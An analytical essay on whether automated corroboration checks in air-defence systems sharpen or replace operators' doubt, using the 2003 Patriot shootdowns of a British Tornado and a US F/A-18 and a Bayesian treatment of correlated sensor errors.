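# Do automated checks on warnings strengthen or replace the operator's own doubt?

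## What does it mean for a machine to have checked a warning?

Air-defence systems watch for aircraft and missiles that may be attacking. Early-warning systems do the same at longer range, mostly for ballistic missiles. In both, computers process data from sensors such as radars, and a few people on duty decide what to do. Both produce false warnings. Interference can make a nonexistent object appear on the screen, and a friendly aircraft can look like an enemy one. A crew that believes such a warning may attack its own side, which is called fratricide. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews did this twice, shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

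Engineers have added automated corroboration checks to catch such errors. Each check compares a warning with other evidence, such as a second sensor or an identification reply, before or while a person sees the warning. The person on duty can also question the warning, and the check might sharpen that questioning or end it.

### From echo to launch

Patriot is a convenient example because the US Army has published its sequence. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army field manual, lists the radar's jobs as searching, detecting, classifying, identifying and tracking. Detection means that an echo stands out from the background noise. A single echo is poor evidence, so software links successive echoes into a track, the system's running record of one object's position, course and assigned identity. Classification assigns the object a type, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or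 an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's own signal. Identification determines whose it is. The radar sends its data to a computer in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin where the crew sits, and each target is labeled there as unknown, friendly or hostile. Once a target is labeled hostile, the computer can send a launch command to one of the battery's launchers.

The crew's role at the end of this chain depends on which of two modes the system is in. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on such systems for more than 35 years, much of that time for the Army, describes both in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew is supposed to bring in outside information while the system works out what the object is, and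 can still abort the missile in flight. If the system wrongly classifies an object as hostile, an operator must therefore approve the mistake before it does harm in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it can do harm if nobody objects in time.

A check can come at any stage of the process. Early on, tracking software can discard an echo that fails to reappear where a moving object would be, without anyone in the cabin knowing. After classification, a computer can compare the track with another radar's before the symbol reaches the screen. Once the symbol is up, a person can start the check by hand, as a gunner with a Stinger (a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile) does when he presses a switch to query an aircraft. When the check comes later, the crew has already seen more and has less time to use the answer.

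### What counts as other evidence

The simplest check is confirmation by a second sensor. *FM 44-100-2*, the manual to which the Patriot chapter belongs, describes how battalions with short-range weapons receive early warning and identification from AWACS, the US Air Force's radar aircraft. Their equipment correlates those data with reports from Patriot and the battalion's own sensors, then broadcasts the result to the firing units. A sensor can also add information that an ordinary radar track lacks. For example, a jet engine's spinning blades shift the frequency of a radar echo in a pattern characteristic of the engine type. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, pointed out in *Who Goes There* (1993) that this identifies the engine but not the aircraft, since the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport use the same engine. It also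 reported that the armed services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy.

Checking a warning with a second unit brings in another crew as well as another radar. Neighbouring Patriot battalions can exchange track data, and the directors at brigade and battalion have a voice circuit reserved for identification. The second unit's agreement is a separate check only if that unit has detected the object itself, because a track it received over the data link just repeats the original warning.

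IFF (identification friend or foe) sends a coded radio question to an aircraft, and a correct reply marks the aircraft as friendly. The American Mark XII system sends the question at 1.03 GHz and receives the reply at 1.09 GHz. In Mode 4, the encrypted form, the question starts with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 more that prove it comes from a friendly set. The aircraft's transponder replies only to a valid question, sending three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. The antenna that sends the question points where the radar points, so the software can attach the reply to a particular track.

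This check can show that a target is friendly but not that it is hostile, since silence may mean an enemy, a jammed or switched-off transponder, or an ally who never had the equipment. The American services knew this weakness well. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four services approved three months before the invasion of Iraq, set out procedures for situations that hinder Mode 4.

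The last of the common checks compares speed and path with expected values. A ballistic missile on its way down is faster and steeper than any aircraft, so a track that levels off and slows is not a ballistic missile. If AWACS has followed an aircraft since it left an enemy airfield, few people would dispute whose it is, but the radar can lose track when two aircraft fly close together or one passes behind a mountain. Commanders also draw zones from which they exclude all friendly aircraft, so that a battery can treat anything inside as hostile. The 1991 Gulf War suggests that this rule is unreliable. *Who Goes There* records numerous violations of the Army's air-defence areas. It also records no friendly aircraft lost to ground-based missiles, but attributes this to a standing order that kept Patriot from firing at aircraft at all.

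Another weakness of speed and path tests is that they often reuse the measurements behind the warning. They will catch a track that contradicts itself, but a crew needs evidence from another source to catch a false track that happens to move like a missile.

### Hide, mark or grade

A designer can use the result of a check to hide any warning that fails. This keeps the screen clear, but the operator never sees the hidden warnings and so cannot question their removal. For those warnings, the check completely replaces the operator's judgement, whatever the operator's character or training.

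A machine can also label a warning and leave it on the screen. The Sentinel radar, which alerts short-range units, labels its tracks unknown, designated unknown, or known/friendly. The operator sees the result of the check but little about the reasons for it. A "friendly" label can be based on an encrypted reply or on much weaker evidence.

The designer can also pass the warning on with a grade that reflects how strong the evidence is. The Stinger does this in a simple way with sounds, described in the US Army manual *FM 44-46*. After its first query, the set tries again in Mode 3, the open mode that civilian airliners also use. A reply in that mode produces a beep of a second and a half, meaning "possible friend". A wrong reply, or none, produces a string of short beeps, meaning "unknown". If the gunner hears nothing, the equipment is faulty or not connected. So the gunner can tell weak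 evidence of a friend from no evidence, and both from a check that never ran. Patriot's identity labels are also partly graded, with "assumed friend" separate from "true friend".

### Hits, misses and the threshold

Whether a warning appears depends on a threshold. Suppose software scores every tracked object by how much it resembles an attacking missile, and raises a warning when the score passes a set value. A real threat that triggers a warning is a hit, and one that does not is a miss. A harmless object that triggers a warning is a false alarm. If some harmless objects score higher than some threats, no threshold can eliminate both misses and false alarms.

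In an invented example of the trade-off, harmless objects score 0 on average and threats score 2, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Hits (share of threats) | Misses (share of threats) | False alarms (share of harmless objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 31% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts false alarms by more than three quarters and lets through more than four times as many threats. A check that hides warnings without any fresh evidence behind it does just this, under another name. Fresh evidence is different, because it pushes the two averages apart, and then both errors can fall together. (How much a given warning deserves belief also depends on how common real threats are.)

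The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which varies by mission. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a false alarm does far less harm than a miss. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where some of the traffic is friendly. Hawley thought the borrowed logic too "brittle" for this, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He left those to human operators, "if they have the time and expertise".

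### Doubt, and the ways it fails

Operator doubt means that the person on duty uses other information to question a warning, in a way that could change what the crew does. For example, a director might hold fire on a missile track while he asks whether the next battery's radar also shows it. Feeling uneasy but firing anyway does not count, and neither does completing a checklist that cannot stop the launch.

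Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. For example, an operator sees the label "hostile" and never looks at the track's height or speed. Complacency is monitoring or checking a machine less than its actual reliability justifies. For example, a crew stops comparing tracks with the day's flight schedule after a month in which the labels seemed correct, although some are still wrong every week. Complacency is defined relative to reliability because looking less often at a machine that almost never fails may be a sensible use of attention.

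Relying on a machine's check can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, as when a crew fires at a supposed missile that its own screen shows flying level towards a friendly airfield. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a cruise missile gets through because the software dropped its track and nobody was watching the raw radar picture. If a crew had no information that contradicted a false warning, believing it was a mistake but not a commission error, so nobody can conclude that the crew was biased without first establishing what it could have known.

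Researchers define automation bias and complacency differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias broadly as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and count falling vigilance as part of it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey observed that most earlier work had treated the two separately, and proposed a single account based on attention. They found complacency where an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one, conditions much like those in a cabin under attack.

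### Two answers

On one view, automated checks strengthen the operator's doubt. A crew can question only so many warnings, and each obvious error that a machine removes leaves more time for the rest. Even Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automatic firing, accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to do by hand. A check result such as "No second radar holds this track" also gives the operator a better starting point for questions than a bare symbol does. After 2003 the Army began to teach Patriot trainees how to query the system to confirm or disconfirm its classifications.

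The opposing view is that operators rely on the machine's check instead of questioning the warning themselves. Even a diligent operator can do this, because someone who has watched a hundred checked warnings turn out to be right has correctly learnt that the machine is usually reliable. This misleads them only on the rare day when the check is wrong. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this sort of supervision. He holds that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he describes how the Army cut both the training and the experience of its crews after Patriot's apparent success in 1991.

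Overall accuracy can't show whether an automated check strengthens or replaces operators' doubt, because it can rise even when they doubt less. Suppose that operators without a check catch 70 of 100 false warnings, and that a new check removes 80 of the 100 before anyone sees them. If the operators stay as sharp as before, they catch 14 of the remaining 20, for a total of 94. If they nearly stop questioning warnings and catch only 4, the total is still 84. A report that gave only the total would show the improvement but not the operators' loss of doubt.

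The way to test these views is to show the same false warnings, all of which got past the check, to operators who know the check passed them and to operators who have no check. If checks strengthen doubt, the operators with the check should spend the time they save on other information and reject more of these warnings. If checks replace doubt, they should look at less information and accept more of the warnings, even with contrary evidence on the screen, and the difference between the groups should grow when operators are busy.

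The test also has to include real threats, since an operator who rejects every warning would get a perfect score on false ones. Kahn and colleagues include a case from the US Navy's Aegis system in which a bias against the automation caused the harm. Doubt strengthens a defence only if operators doubt false warnings more often than true ones.

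## What happened in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned only to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no mission against aircraft, but the rules let them fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile heading for their radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that about 60 batteries took part and that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. It judged eight intercepts successful and the ninth probably so. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, batteries let another six missiles go by because of where they were predicted to land. In two further engagements, Patriots shot down allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

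### How Patriot came to fire automatically

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley and his colleagues had found in early studies that the mode was poorly suited to fighting aircraft.

Ballistic missiles changed this policy. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage the short-range kind, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Stories went round of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nothing worse happened, and the Army came home pleased with the system and inclined to keep using it that way. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this and, by his own account, got nowhere. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything. (Hawley is the only witness to this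 conversation, though the paper does exist, and the Army's laboratory published a version of it in 2005.)

His main complaint was that automatic mode gave crews few options between letting the machine run and taking over. It had few of what he called "decision leverage points", places where an operator could steer the engagement while the computer did the rest.

An officer and an assistant sat at the consoles of each battery. At battalion level, a tactical director worked in the Information and Coordination Central, a mobile command centre that linked the batteries. These were the people who could question a false warning.

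### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, two British Tornados were flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The fullest public account of what happened to the second, ZG710, is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. Below him, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic that the equipment would have provided.

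As the Tornado descended, its path met the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery queried the track by IFF and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen.

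The query seems to have been a weaker check than it looked. Missiles do not answer IFF, so a crew would expect silence from a real one. The Ministry of Defence also explained that Patriot's computer already counted the lack of an IFF reply among the characteristics that marked a track as a hostile missile. A soldier who saw the missile symbol and then learnt that the target had not answered might reasonably have taken the silence as new evidence, although the computer had already counted it. It is not known whether anyone in the cabin reasoned this way.

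Both the battery and the aircraft had IFF problems. The battery's encrypted Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board thought that the battery's poor communications might have made the codes hard to get. ZG710's IFF had a fault. Groundcrew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and it learnt that the cockpit might give no warning of some such failures. The crew had procedures for flying home without IFF but no reason to use them.

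The board listed both the battery's missing codes and the aircraft's faulty IFF set as contributory factors. But if the set's power supply had failed, Mode 1 might well not have worked either, in which case having the right codes on the ground would have made no difference. The published summary does not resolve this.

The board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. Doubt could therefore have helped even if nobody worked out that the object was a Tornado. The crew needed only to wait for less than a minute, but they would have had to do so while a symbol on the screen indicated that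 a missile was heading toward them.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that officials at Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but thought the rules were part of the problem, along with the broad criteria, the training, the battery's isolation, the aircraft's route and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. It also rejected press reports that the airmen had left their IFF switched off.

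### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot could engage, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, classifying tracks and choosing targets as before, but no missile would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. This gave operators a chance to doubt the computer's choice before a missile was fired, which the process had not done before.

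On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Central Command released a summary of its investigation twenty months later, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quoted from it. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also mistook the plane for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and that it threatened American forces directly. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White,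 was killed.

This is one of the clearest official statements that agreement between units can weaken doubt. The second battery's report was a separate check, because its crew had detected the object on their own radar. But both batteries used the same type of radar, and the same fault can cause the same error in both. The command centre's agreement is harder to assess, because it came after the first battery had reported a missile.

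Hawley describes the same event differently. In his account, the system was initially responding to a false ballistic missile track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars, not to a real missile or a misidentified aircraft. The tactical director at battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to engage. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles and the system already had a hostile track, so only the launchers' standby status was preventing them from firing. The order to bring them to ready therefore caused a launch. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18 instead.

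A third, earlier account comes from Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had been living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait but left before the shootdown. He pieced the event together from unnamed Army sources. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) writes that the screen at Echo Battery showed a highly credible missile symbol, unlike the false ones the soldiers had seen before. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the object, that it had been launched from Iraq, and that it would hit Echo Battery. The command centre confirmed the track, and an officer there ordered the launchers up. The soldiers could have pressed a tab to see more data, including whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked.

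### Where the accounts conflict

The most important disagreement is about the order. Central Command described a command centre that had convinced itself and ordered a launch, while Hawley described a director who had not yet decided to launch and did so by accident. Riggs's version agrees with Hawley's on the wording. Riggs published in February 2004, ten months before Central Command's summary and thirteen years before Hawley, so he cannot have taken it from either. Both men may still have ultimately relied on the same Army investigators.

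The versions can be partly reconciled, since an official summary might easily describe an order that released the missiles as an order to launch them. But they imply different causes. If Central Command was right, the operators believed a false warning because several sources appeared to confirm it. If Hawley was right, the second look failed because a person misunderstood what mode the machine was in, and it would have failed the same way for a director who seriously doubted the warning and wanted his launchers ready as a precaution.

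The accounts also disagree about what was on the screen. According to Central Command, the system misclassified a real aircraft. In the other account, it displayed an object that did not exist while a real aircraft happened to be nearby. Whether the crew made a commission error depends on which account is correct. An F/A-18 flies far more slowly than a ballistic missile, so if the track was a real aircraft, the data in the tab that nobody had time to check would have exposed the mistake. A false track might well have shown the speed of a missile, in which case the tab would have supported the system's classification.

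Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed how false tracks of this kind could arise in slides titled *An Informed Guess*. His explanation is conjecture. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. If two Patriot radars of the same type and in the same operating mode are tracking one aircraft, the first may pick up the second's pulse as it bounces off the aircraft and treat it as a late echo of its own. It would then place a second, nonexistent target behind the real one.

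In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol explains that the ghost appears beyond the aircraft by half the extra path length. The extra path length is the delay multiplied by the speed of light, plus any difference in the distance travelled. In his example, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond, in which light covers 30 kilometres, so the ghost would appear about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft if the other term is ignored. Because the radar beam points upwards, the ghost would also appear higher than the aircraft. Postol calculated that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

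This fits Hawley's mention of interference between electromagnetic signals, and it would explain why soldiers saw so many false tracks where batteries stood close together. It would also mean that a second battery, by tracking the aircraft, could have helped create the false missile it appeared to confirm. However, Postol worked from estimated battery positions and textbook geometry, not from recordings of the incident. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, treats such ghost tracks as a settled part of the F/A-18 case, but the slides don't support that much confidence.

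Hawley wrote that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight bias and the reprimand unwarranted. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that there were no plans to punish anyone. Both accounts could be true if a higher authority rejected the board's recommendation. The Post reported that General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, but the spokeswoman did not know its outcome. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news story on an unofficial site, reports that the investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures. It is too weak a source to count against Hawley, who held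 that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the official reviews found and changed

The third friendly-fire incident came two days after the Tornado loss. A Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported no deaths or injuries.

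From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied all three incidents. Its full report is classified, but in the public summary it cautioned that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It still identified three shortfalls.

The board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had shown the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot, AWACS and Aegis exchanged information poorly. The board believed these systems were a long way from routinely sharing data and matching their tracks, though people tended to assume they did, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, the board faulted the way Patriot itself worked, including its displays, software and operating rules. The protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained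 operators to trust it, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in thirty days of war there were nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile by the board's estimate. The board added that batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

The board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, had already gone much further. After the F/A-18 loss, it barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley pointed out that ballistic missile attacks are often too quick for this to be practical, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of action. Patriot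 units launched no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily they faced no more ballistic missiles either. The Air Force still held this authority over Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army also changed its equipment and crew training. It gave each battalion command centre satellite radio for voice and data contact with the higher headquarters that authorises identification and engagement, and it improved the software that identifies objects and matches tracks. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

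### Was trust in the machine to blame?

There is decent evidence that too much trust in the system contributed to the shootdowns. The British board found that training crews to trust the system had contributed to the Tornado loss. The Army's own research, which Hawley worked on, identified misuse of automation, meaning unwarranted trust and over-reliance, as a major contributor to the shootdowns. Central Command's phrase about growing confidence describes something similar for the F/A-18. But there are at least four competing explanations, and they do not all explain the same shootdown.

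The rules of engagement explain a good deal about the Tornado shootdown. They let a battery fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the British board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. A crew following such a rule may seem to have surrendered its judgement to a computer, when its superiors had already done so on its behalf. But the rules permitted firing without requiring it. The pressure to fire early came from doctrine and training, so trust is still part of the explanation, as a policy rather than a failing of two soldiers. The rules matter less for the F/A-18, because that crew believed it was engaging a ballistic missile, which was the job Patriot had been sent to do.

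Poor IFF also explains the Tornado shootdown much better than the F/A-18 one. The British board thought that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing, given within months of the invasion, that rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". If IFF had worked, the operators would have had no misclassification to doubt. But none of the accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown mentions an IFF failure, and if the track was a ghost, there was no transponder at that position to answer a query.

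The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little contact with other units, and the British board thought that a wider picture would probably have helped it recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 was in contact with a second battery and the battalion, but the information it received from them supported the error. More links would have helped that crew on 2 April only if they had provided a different kind of evidence, such as a track from an AWACS that had followed the two jets from their target. The Defense Science Board meant links of this kind when it complained that batteries were alone, so a battery could be isolated in this sense even if it had good communications with other Patriots.

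The remaining explanation places the cause years before the shootdowns. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Requirements, design, building and testing follow in strict order, and soldiers try the product only when it has become too expensive to change. The article traces this to the Patriot modernisation contract that the manufacturer, Raytheon, won in 1985. It also cites Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, who reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault, and operators did not learn about it in training. The Army Research Laboratory's project on the shootdowns began as an inquiry into crew vigilance. After covering twenty years of Patriot's history, it ended with a warning against blaming the crews too much.

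*Machine Failing* explains persuasively why the machine was wrong and why its operators had so little basis for questioning it. It is less convincing when it claims that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much because they had little time or information to overrule the system. The British board's finding about delay counts against this claim, at least for the Tornado. An operator who knew that descending aircraft sometimes looked like anti-radiation missiles, and that the label tended to change after a few seconds, would have had a reason to wait and some idea of how long. The acquisition process left operators without that knowledge, so bad procurement and misplaced trust are better understood as two stages of one failure than as competing explanations.

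Outside researchers have drawn opposite lessons from cases like these. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, lists the F/A-18 among its examples of fallible human judgement. It argues that having a person at the trigger is no guarantee against mistakes, and that human control should cover the whole targeting process. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on automation in air defence, argues that automation has in some situations left people with "effectively meaningless" control. The Tornado fits the second view better. The crew's decision was real in law, but other people had already made the decisions about criteria, codes, routes and rules, and the crew could only choose whether to hesitate.

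Under the strict definition, automation bias is unproven in both shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no working source that contradicted the missile symbol, and the British summary does not describe what else was on the crew's screen. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 may have been able to call up contrary data by pressing one button, or may have had none.

### Crews that did doubt

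These soldiers did not believe everything the screen showed them. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs and his camera team repeatedly watched false missile tracks appear at the battalion in Kuwait. The soldiers had never seen anything like it and struggled to tell false tracks from real ones. An officer wrote daily reports on the problem for higher command, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them. A leaked Army document later showed that a battery in Jordan had met false tracks before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

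Riggs once saw soldiers watching the symbol of an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. In this case, someone outside the room raised the doubt. Soldiers could also doubt a real threat. When a neighbouring battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war, one of its soldiers admitted that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

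Riggs's sources also described two cases in which a crew held its fire. On the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, saw the other jet of the pair change on its screens from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Alpha was ordered to launch, but its officers waited and looked more closely at the flight data, and the jet flew on. The next day, the screens of Echo Battery, which had fired on White, showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers did not trust the system and did not fire.

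The Alpha case is the closest the record has to a controlled comparison. Alpha had the same equipment as Echo and faced a similar false track on the same night, but it had more time because it was further to the rear and the supposed missile was not about to land on it. This suggests that Echo's crew might also have questioned the track if it had had another half minute.

The Echo case is only weak evidence that corroboration drives out doubt. The battery fired when the command centre confirmed the warning and held back the next day when it had no confirmation. But the second warning was of fifteen simultaneous missiles, which would be hard to believe in any circumstances, and by then the battery's officers may well have learnt what they had hit the night before. Both accounts also come from people Riggs did not name, whereas he saw the scenes in Kuwait himself.

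Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is even roughly right, crews or their procedures let nearly all of them pass without firing, and the inquiries concentrated on the ones that led to deaths. Nobody has published a count of how many false tracks operators rejected by their own judgement, how many disappeared before anyone had to decide whether to fire, and how many led a contractor to step in and stop the crew from firing. Without those figures, we cannot tell from two fatal mistakes how much operators generally doubted Patriot, or whether corroboration made them doubt it less.

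Central Command reported what the operators came to believe on 2 April, but the published account of its findings does not cover which data they looked at or stopped looking at as their confidence grew. Patriot batteries carry recorders that might have shown this. According to Riggs, the recorders had a long history of breaking down, spares were short, and none in the battalion was working on the night of the shootdown.

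## When does agreement between sensors make a warning more believable?

On 2 April 2003, operators at three Patriot posts grew more confident because their reports matched. How much a match should raise confidence depends on how common real missiles are, how well each sensor tells them from aircraft, and how often the second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes. Crews rarely know how often mistakes are repeated, which can matter more than the other two factors.

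### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. If one track in five is a missile, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and odds of *x* correspond to a probability of *x*/(1 + *x*). The likelihood ratio of a report is its probability if the threat is real divided by its probability if the threat is not real. If a sensor warns of a threat for 99% of missiles and 0.1% of aircraft, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.001, or 990.

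For two reports, the rule is:

odds after both reports = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2, given report 1

The second sensor's ratio is calculated given report 1, so it compares how often that sensor warns of real missiles that the first sensor has already reported with how often it warns of aircraft that the first sensor has already mistaken for missiles. If the second sensor always copies the first, it warns every time in both cases, so its ratio is 1 and its agreement does not change the odds.

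### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board's figures for the 2003 war imply prior odds of 9 to 41,000, or about 1 to 4,600, that a given object was a missile, if each sortie counts as one harmless object. The error rates that follow are invented and are not Patriot's.

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of missiles and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of aircraft. If it observed 9 missiles and 41,000 aircraft, it would give about 9 true warnings and 41 false ones, so its predictive value, the share of warnings that are true, would be about 18%. The odds form gives the same answer. Prior odds of 9/41,000 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 990 (99% / 0.1%) give odds of 0.217, or a probability of about 18%.

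The cause is the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the sensor looks at. If the same traffic included 900 missiles, the same sensor would have a predictive value of about 96%. This explains the board's complaint that trust in the software suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 war.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, its agreement multiplies the odds that a warning is real by another 990, to about 215. The predictive value rises to 99.5%. The expected number of false warnings falls from 41 to 0.04, or roughly one in every 25 such wars.

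If the second sensor instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.5, or about 2. The odds rise only to 0.43 and the predictive value to 30%. About 20 false warnings would remain beside 9 true ones, each of them with two sensors in agreement. The amount of overlap makes an enormous difference:

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False warnings left | Predictive value of a double warning |
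|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (fully independent) | 0.04 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 96% |
| 10% | 4 | 68% |
| 50% | 20.5 | 30% |
| 100% | 41 | 18% |

In every row, the second sensor detects 99% of missiles and raises false alarms on 0.1% of aircraft. Testing it alone would give the same result each time, so only a joint test can reveal how often it repeats the first sensor's false alarms. To be about 95% sure that this overlap is below 1%, testers would have to see some 300 false alarms from the first sensor without the second repeating any. At one false alarm per thousand flights, that would take 300,000 flights, seven times the traffic of the 2003 war.

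Counting one object per sortie may also overstate the sensor's predictive value, since batteries may have observed the same aircraft many times. If each of a million observations had a 0.1% chance of producing a false warning, there would be about 1,000 false warnings, and a single sensor's predictive value would be under 1%. A count of flights also leaves out any ghost tracks. The 18% is an illustration, not an estimate for Patriot.

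### What a person adds

An operator who judges the warning after both sensors have agreed is a third source of evidence, and the same rule applies. If she rejects half of the remaining false warnings and mistakenly rejects 5% of the real ones, her acceptance of a warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and raises the predictive value from 30% to about 45%.

The operator has to reject half of the false warnings that both sensors have confirmed. This is hard because she needs information that neither sensor used, such as the day's flight schedule, a call to an AWACS crew, or the knowledge that descending aircraft can look like missiles. If she only re-reads the symbol, speed and heading on which the software based its classification, and reaches the same conclusion, her judgement adds no information. Its likelihood ratio is 1 and the predictive value stays at 30%, even though the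 log would show three agreeing judgements.

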